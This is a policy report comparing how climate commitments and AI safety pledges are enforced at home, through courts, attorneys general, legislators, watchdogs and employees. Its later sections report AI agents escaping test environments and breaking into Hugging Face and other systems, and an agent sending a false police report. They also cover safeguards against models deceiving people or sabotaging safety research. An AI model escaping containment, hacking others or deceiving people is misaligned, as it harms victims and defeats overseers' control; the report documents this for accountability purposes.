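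Most of these are duties of conduct. A government does not automatically break the law when it misses its target, but it does if it never made a serious effort to reach it. How much each country must do depends partly on its means. The opinion therefore helps a litigant show that a target can be unlawfully weak, but not how large the target should be. The environmental law organisation ClientEarth (2026) has published notes on using the opinion to challenge governments' overall targets.

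Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes three national courts that used the opinion in its first year. In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court considered a claim by hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en people that the government was not meeting its climate commitments. Canada is a dualist country, so its courts cannot enforce the Paris Agreement directly. The judge struck out the claim as too broad but let the chiefs rewrite it. The judge also said courts could use the opinion when interpreting Canadian law.

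The second was the Hague District Court, in a case about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. On 28 January 2026 it ruled for Greenpeace, which had sued on the islanders' behalf. The court held that the government was not making a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C and had discriminated against the islanders by planning less for their protection than for that of people in the European Netherlands. Quoting the advisory opinion, it said that a government does not meet its obligations by adopting a policy "as a mere formality".

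The Hague District Court ordered the Dutch government to set binding interim targets for the whole economy within eighteen months, according to the court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*. The government must also publish its remaining share of the global carbon budget, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Dutch Court Draws On ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026) notes, and carry out a plan by 2030 to protect Bonaire. The court did not set any percentages, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026). That left the government more freedom than *Urgenda* had. The case is under appeal.

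In June 2026 a Paris court applied the opinion to a company. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish plans for preventing serious harm to human rights and the environment. TotalEnergies argued that the law could not cover climate change, because no company could stop it alone and the Paris Agreement binds only states. The court disagreed. It cited the opinion as one of its reasons for reading "environment" to include the climate, and gave the company six months to include in its plan the emissions from burning its oil and gas.

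In all three cases, the outcome still depended mainly on domestic law. The Dutch judges could draw on the European convention, *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and might well have reached the same result without the opinion. The French judges had a statute to apply. Lawyers expected the opinion to carry the most weight in Europe and much less in the United States, where nearly two thirds of the world's climate cases are under way (The Star, *World Court climate opinion turns up the legal heat on governments*, 2025).

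### How governments respond when they lose

Germany responded fastest. Less than two weeks after the court published its decision in *Neubauer*, the cabinet approved a bill that moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The amended law took effect on 31 August 2021 and raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, according to University College Cork's *Neubauer, et al. v. Germany*. The court had not required parliament to raise the 2030 target.

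The ruling clearly affected the timing, but it came five months before a federal election, when the Greens were leading some polls. The European Union had also just raised its 2030 target, which would have required deeper German cuts anyway. Politicians who already wanted a stricter law, or feared losing votes to those who did, could use the ruling to get one quickly.

Swiss politicians had less reason to give way. In June 2024 both chambers of parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough to comply with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and the government took much the same view that August. The committee of European governments that supervises compliance with the Strasbourg court's judgments asked for more evidence in March 2025, but it cannot write a Swiss carbon budget. Swiss voters had approved a net zero law in 2023, before the judgment, so the government could also say it was following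 the public's wishes.

Courts can keep a case open, which gives campaigners further chances to press the government. In 2023, the Conseil d'État found that France had still not done enough to comply with its *Grande-Synthe* ruling. It ordered more measures by June 2024 but did not impose a fine.

A Pakistani court supervised the government more closely. In 2015 a farmer, Ashgar Leghari, complained that officials had done almost nothing to carry out the government's own climate policy. The Lahore High Court set up a commission to oversee the work, which reported in 2018 that officials had completed about two thirds of the priority measures. That is a better record than the Dutch government's in the first four years after *Urgenda*, although the figure measures completed tasks, not reductions in emissions or flood damage.

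*Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (2026), an AFP report in the Taipei Times, credits lawsuits with more climate-friendly policies in several countries, including the Netherlands and Pakistan. The evidence that lawsuits change policy is much stronger than the evidence that they lower emissions, which also depend on fuel prices, the economy and the weather. The ICJ's advisory opinion has had less time to affect policy. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) found that it had led to few concrete policy changes nine months after the court issued it. If the Bonaire ruling survives its appeal, the Dutch government will have to put its new targets into law by about the end of July 2027.

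## What international AI commitments give domestic enforcers to use

Campaigners who won climate cases in the Netherlands had a published figure, a government that had endorsed it and a domestic law that judges could apply to it. Governments and companies have made many promises about advanced AI since 2023, but hardly any come with all three. How useful a promise is to domestic enforcers depends on who made it, whether the public can read it, whether anyone can measure a breach, who may complain and what remedy follows.

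| Commitment | Who promised | Public text | Measurable breach | Who may complain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No formal channel | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Yes | Partly | No formal channel | None |
| Hiroshima Process reporting scheme, 2025 | Companies that volunteer | Yes, with their reports | Only a missing report | No formal channel | None |
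| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK | Yes | No | No formal channel | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Yes | No | No formal channel | None |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Summary only | No | The other government | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Two presidents | No | No | The other government | None |
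| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Yes | Partly | Other parties, and individuals through national bodies | Depends on domestic law |

The last row describes what the convention would offer once in force.

### What governments promised at the summits

Countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. A campaigner can quote the declaration to a minister who dismisses such risks. But it contains no target or deadline, so almost any policy is compatible with it.

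Governments came closest to a measurable promise in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 nations went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. A shared threshold could give domestic enforcers a standard to hold governments to, as the 25 to 40 per cent range did for Dutch emissions, but the governments promised only to work on one.

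The Paris summit of February 2025 produced only a general statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no limit on what developers may build. More governments have joined as the texts have moved away from specific dangers, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect, since shallow agreements are easier to accept than deep ones.

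### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more specific, but governments did not make them. The signatories were frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and a few other technology firms. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set out:

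- thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- what it would do if a model reached them.

In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Outsiders can easily check whether companies met the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 20 organisations had joined by February 2025. In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Anyone could have named the signatories that had not published one, but no institution was responsible for asking them why.

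The central promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a biological weapon. In a test, 20 per cent of novices complete a key step with an internet search and 30 per cent complete it with the model. The company could call this ten-point difference insignificant. If it had promised to allow no more than a five-point difference, the same result would be a clear breach.

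The Seoul text partly addresses this problem. It says that people should be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and that thresholds should take account of relevant international agreements. However, no international agreement sets a level of acceptable risk. Companies will consult their home governments only "as appropriate", according to the UK government's announcement of the pledge. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information, and they may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

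When a company breaks the Seoul pledge, no government has broken a promise. The United States never promised other countries that OpenAI would keep its thresholds, so if OpenAI ignores them, an American voter cannot accuse the president of breaking an international commitment. Enforcement has to start with the company, through its customers, employees or investors, or through a domestic law that covers its conduct.

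Domestic enforcers' options therefore depend on where the company is based. The first sixteen signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. A French consumer group can sue and publish freely, while critics of the two Emirati signatories have no competitive national elections to use and little freedom to protest.

An earlier case shows that companies can clearly break a promise and face few consequences. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that, nearly six months later, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for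 themselves. Developers did give the institute early access to several later models, and the publicity may have helped, but the institute could not compel them.

### Reports without a review

The G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and through it published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI developers. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, test models and secure them against theft. The OECD publishes the answers, and about twenty organisations had reported by mid-2025.

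Asking companies the same questions makes it easier to compare them and to notice when one changes its account. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and no committee questions the companies about them as the torture committee questions governments. A university laboratory that finds a claim false can publish its results but has no hearing at which to present them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

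On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly.

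Each government wants warnings from the other, which may be enough to sustain the channel. But the public has little way to check whether it is working. If an American laboratory loses control of a system that damages Chinese networks and the US government does not warn China, a member of Congress cannot show that this broke the agreement without knowing which incidents it covers. Publishing the types of incident that must be reported, and the deadline for reporting them, would make a breach possible to prove without revealing what either side said.

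Even less is known about the understanding the two presidents reached in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a comparable promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House did include that promise in its written account of their meeting.

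Legislators can ask about Bessent's remark, but they have no text to check the answer against. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer who approves 200 machine-proposed targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each one. A government could call that human involvement, and nothing published in either country would contradict it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the EU, that includes the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

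The Council of Europe convention offers most to someone harmed by a particular decision. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to refuse a woman housing benefit. If the system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires her government to have rules ensuring that someone documents the system, that she receives enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. Without the documents, she might never find out that the system had mixed up her case with another claimant's.

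The convention requires governments to provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations do, and in a way that fits their domestic legal systems. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report says that the convention is not intended to create new human rights. The woman would therefore gain better evidence for a claim she might already have, and a judge in a dualist country would still need a domestic statute.

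Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance. The body must work independently and have the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. Like a climate council, it could supply findings for campaigners to cite. Governments may give the task to an existing regulator. The explanatory report also allows oversight from within a government body if the overseers are far enough removed from the people they oversee.

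International supervision is weaker under the AI convention than under the torture convention. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the reports go to a conference of the parties' own governments, which also decides their format. The convention does not create a committee of independent experts or set a timetable for the conference to meet. The conference may hold public hearings, and its rules of procedure could give shadow reports a formal place. It can also recommend how to interpret the convention, and a national judge could cite these recommendations, though they would not bind anyone. Governments must settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court has automatic authority to decide them.

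### What the convention leaves out

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still applies to those activities. A journalist who discovers that an intelligence service is using AI to monitor reporters might have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the AI convention would probably add nothing to it.

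The convention also excludes research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test that let a model attack a real hospital's computers, but probably not a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory, even if a thief could steal the model. This is a serious gap for AI safety because the Seoul pledge covers development as well as release.

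Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, they can choose either to apply its principles and obligations or to take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet a binding treaty duty by encouraging companies to keep a non-binding pledge.

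The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) objected to this arrangement. In its opinion on the draft, it said it had always wanted the convention to cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports PACE's regret that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness.

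Each government must at least declare publicly which option it has chosen, so campaigners can hold it to that choice. Norway promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. However, a government can amend its declaration at any time.

### Who has ratified it

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May.

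The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and it joined on behalf of its own members, none of which is listed separately as a signatory. The three must come from the fifteen member states that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four signatories ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, so American ratification looks unlikely for now.

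The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far mostly lets governments express support for a principle. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on his work, suggests that governments may hesitate because the conference could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, perhaps while competitors accept no such duties. It adds that signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty is too general to help most litigants, because a slow or weak AI policy would hardly defeat the purpose of such a flexible treaty.

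The convention has so far had almost no effect on the EU's rules for companies operating in Europe. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to them through its AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024, before signing the convention. In July 2026, two months after ratifying, the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If the convention comes into force, opponents of a further delay could argue that the EU needs those rules to meet its treaty obligations.

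The convention could also influence how judges interpret existing rights. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, can be used to interpret and develop human rights standards. The *Urgenda* judges used non-binding climate agreements in a similar way. But principles this broad are more likely to help a court decide whether a government explained a decision properly than whether a model is too dangerous to release.

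### Laws that repeat the pledges

Domestic legislators have turned parts of the Seoul pledge into law, and these laws give enforcers much more to use than the pledge itself.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it, much as they promised in Seoul. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to companies that don't sign.

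The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the developer. The Act gives individuals no general right to sue, but it amended an EU directive to let approved consumer organisations bring collective cases over breaches that harm consumers. They may struggle to show such harm when a developer has tested a model badly but nothing has yet gone wrong.

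California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework.

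SB 53 therefore gives the Seoul pledge some legal force. A company still writes its own thresholds, but ignoring them can now be illegal. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it takes in $20 billion, so the publicity may hurt more than the fine. Members of the public can report an incident to the state but cannot sue the company for breaking its framework. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for certain safety disclosures, which matters because they are often the only people who know that a test went badly.

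New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same model. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private parties cannot sue under the Act. Illinois's SB 315 makes Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers.

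### When a broken promise misleads customers

Consumer law can apply even where no AI statute does, because a company that advertises safety promises and then ignores them may be deceiving its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Individuals cannot sue under the federal law, but they often can under state laws. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets them sue only if they lost money or property because of the deception. A subscriber would probably have to show that she paid for a chatbot partly because of its maker's safety promises, which few subscribers could do.

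European law is a closer fit. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers companies that claim to follow a code of conduct and then break it. It applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, the company has told customers that it is bound by the code, and the breach is likely to affect what an average consumer buys. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date might be firm enough, but a promise to keep "severe" risks "tolerable" might not be. National authorities and consumer organisations can bring such cases, and consumers harmed by an unfair practice have remedies of their own.

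Trump and six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligation, so nobody can take a signatory to court under the accord for failing to appoint an auditor. A signatory that falsely tells customers an auditor has approved its safety controls may have broken consumer law, and a large developer may also have broken SB 53. The accord could still become useful to enforcers if a legislature copied its terms into a statute or a government agency wrote them into its contracts.

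### Whether a court could use a Seoul threshold

The first step of the Dutch argument would be the easiest to reproduce. Negligence law in many countries already requires companies to take reasonable care, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect life, including by regulating dangerous activities. A claimant could ask a judge to use a Seoul threshold to decide what these duties mean for AI.

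The next steps are missing because AI researchers have nothing like the IPCC's range for emissions cuts. They do not agree on how much risk a model should be allowed to pose or how to measure it. The figures in existing laws serve other purposes. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations needs stricter rules, but this threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not which models are safe. California uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries to define a catastrophe but does not set an acceptable chance of one.

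Anyone making a case against a government would also have no official promise to hold it to. The governments at Seoul said only that they would work on thresholds, and the existing thresholds are the companies' own.

A case against a company looks more promising in one respect. The Shell case failed because there was no agreed percentage, but an AI developer with a published framework has chosen its own limit. If it released a model above that limit and people died, their families could argue that it had ignored its own judgment of what was safe. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, without treating every breach as negligence. This is sensible, because a company that would automatically lose for missing a strict threshold would have an incentive to write a vague one or none at all.

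Stopping a release before anyone is hurt would be harder. A claimant in an American federal court would need standing, and a small increase in the risk of a disaster that could affect anyone is unlikely to be enough. Proof would also be a problem because the developer usually holds the best evidence about an unreleased model, whereas the Netherlands published its emissions every year. An official body would have to test the model, or at least check the developer's tests, and be free to publish what it found.

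European claimants might do better with a more modest claim. Like the Swiss women in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, they could argue that a government had left a known danger to life without any effective rules. EU governments would have a strong defence in the AI Act. The argument would have more force in Britain, which is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights but has no comparable statute for frontier AI. A judge would first have to accept, however, that the danger was real and immediate enough to require such a statute.

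## Who could enforce AI safety commitments at home

Britain has no statute for frontier AI, but its politicians have made the clearest attempt so far to hold a company to the Seoul pledge. In August 2025 they accused Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, of breaking it. Most of the larger campaigns and inquiries since then have relied on domestic law and responded to AI systems that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

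The table gives a rough judgement of how well placed each possible enforcer is.

| Possible enforcer | Stake | Leverage | Information | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Votes and reputation | High with a majority, low without one | Mostly what companies tell them | Strong |
| Attorneys general and regulators | Public duty, often re-election | High | Subpoenas and mandatory reports | Strong |
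| Watchdog groups | Their cause | Low unless they can sue | Public documents | Small but lasting |
| Employees | Safety, set against pay and shares | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Voters | Large but thinly spread | High at elections | Low | Weak |
| Auditors and insurers | Fees and losses | Moderate where a law or customer requires them | High if they get access | Still forming |
| Firms harmed by AI | Direct losses | Moderate | High about their own case | Varies |
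| Rival developers | Market share | Moderate | Fairly high | Strong |

### The complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing the results of its safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration and again under the G7's code of conduct. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a six-page summary three weeks after the release. A longer report followed in late June.

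The campaign group PauseAI UK organised a letter of protest, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The group's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, though TIME reported 60. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

They accused Google of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, which commits companies to public transparency about safety testing and the role of governments and other outsiders in it. Google had labelled the model "experimental", but the signatories argued that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports and name each model's outside testers.

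Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had earlier refused to confirm the institute's involvement, so the signatories got part of what they wanted. But in the reply that Nolan quotes, Google did not say whether the institute had tested the model before its release, and it gave no timetable.

The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its opinion would have carried weight. In *Google*, a written answer to Parliament that July, the minister Clark (2025) said only that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, and did not assess whether Google had done so.

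Nolan reports that Meta's document on its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's. However, Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain, so it was the one British politicians had the best chance of influencing.

They have less influence over American companies. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Critics called for compulsory testing, but Anthropic had no legal duty to submit the model.

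### Watchdogs and the California law

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, has had a firmer basis for complaints since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began to require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February, the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

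OpenAI argued that a high-risk model needed these safeguards only if it could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It also called its framework's wording ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from ambiguous wording, unless a court or regulator interprets the ambiguity against it.

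The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In September the Midas Project complained again, this time that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of the danger of losing control of them (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Such complaints need only public documents and a careful reader, so even a small group can make them. But the group cannot sue under SB 53 and must persuade the attorney general to act. The state also has information that the group lacks. Large developers must send its emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*,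 2026). The state's public records law does not cover these summaries. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California handles such matters will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Hugging Face was one of the "fire alarms" in Dai's theory, a victim who notices the harm without any monitoring programme.

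A victim may have less reason to pursue the matter. American law lets victims of hacking claim damages, but they generally have to show that someone gained access intentionally, a test that is hard to apply to an agent nobody told to attack. Hugging Face, one of the victims, also agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and whose chief executive opposes new AI regulation. Public bodies may be more persistent. After OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health statistics portal, the prime minister disclosed the breach himself.

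Members of the US Congress took up the case within weeks. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests, and 22 wrote to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three companies' systems (Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). OpenAI answered that it was developing automatic shutdown and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests, but its reply did not include a log of the attack. Greg Casar, who had led the request with Doris Matsui, called the company's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning", according to The Indian Express.

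Casar and Matsui had little power to insist because their party was in the minority, and House committees normally issue subpoenas through the chair or by majority vote. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so from January their committee chairs will be able to demand the log. A bill to let officials shut down dangerous models was pending when OpenAI replied. President Trump had already complained that legislators wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

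In October a House of Commons committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's regional policy chief cited the company's cancellation of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it took safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. His counterpart at Anthropic acknowledged that AI might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Australia held a hearing the same month. Such hearings do not require companies to change their tests, but they put companies' claims on the public record, where a regulator or former employee can later contradict them.

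### Attorneys general and private lawsuits

State attorneys general have more leverage because they can demand documents and go to court. On 4 August, Republican attorneys general from 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported problems, and suspend the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Their letter said OpenAI had failed to check that its isolated test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

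Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to children, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models. Florida's request was probably not the main reason, since the company was also dealing with further escapes by its agents.

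California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He says the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

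OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

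California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each of OpenAI's two corporate bodies, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests models, or to give up profits, would matter more.

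Bonta also has a promise OpenAI made directly to him. In April 2025 more than 50 Californian organisations petitioned him to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business (Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025)). He later allowed a restructuring but obtained a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Unlike the Seoul pledge, this promise has an official who can enforce it. Bonta got it because California supervises charities, and OpenAI began as one.

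Four nonprofit organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

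California's unfair competition law requires plaintiffs to show they lost money or property. The groups say they did because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument could plausibly give them standing, since the state's supreme court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to define "more capable" and then halt most of an industry's development. That is closer to what the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted than to the Dutch order for a 25 per cent cut.

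An earlier lawsuit relied more directly on broken promises. In 2025, a Hawaii resident sued in federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI introduced the kind of safety measures it had called for. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

### What employees can reveal

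Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or ignored its results. California's SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this group. Another California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

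Many employees also own shares in their company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

By August 2026, according to Reuters, more than 1,100 technology workers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking Washington to back international work on ways to control how fast advanced AI develops. The signers did not accuse anyone of breaking an existing commitment. They included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. The letter may have made it easier for these executives to support a slowdown publicly, but it is weak evidence that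 employees can force a company to change course, because Amodei had signed it himself.

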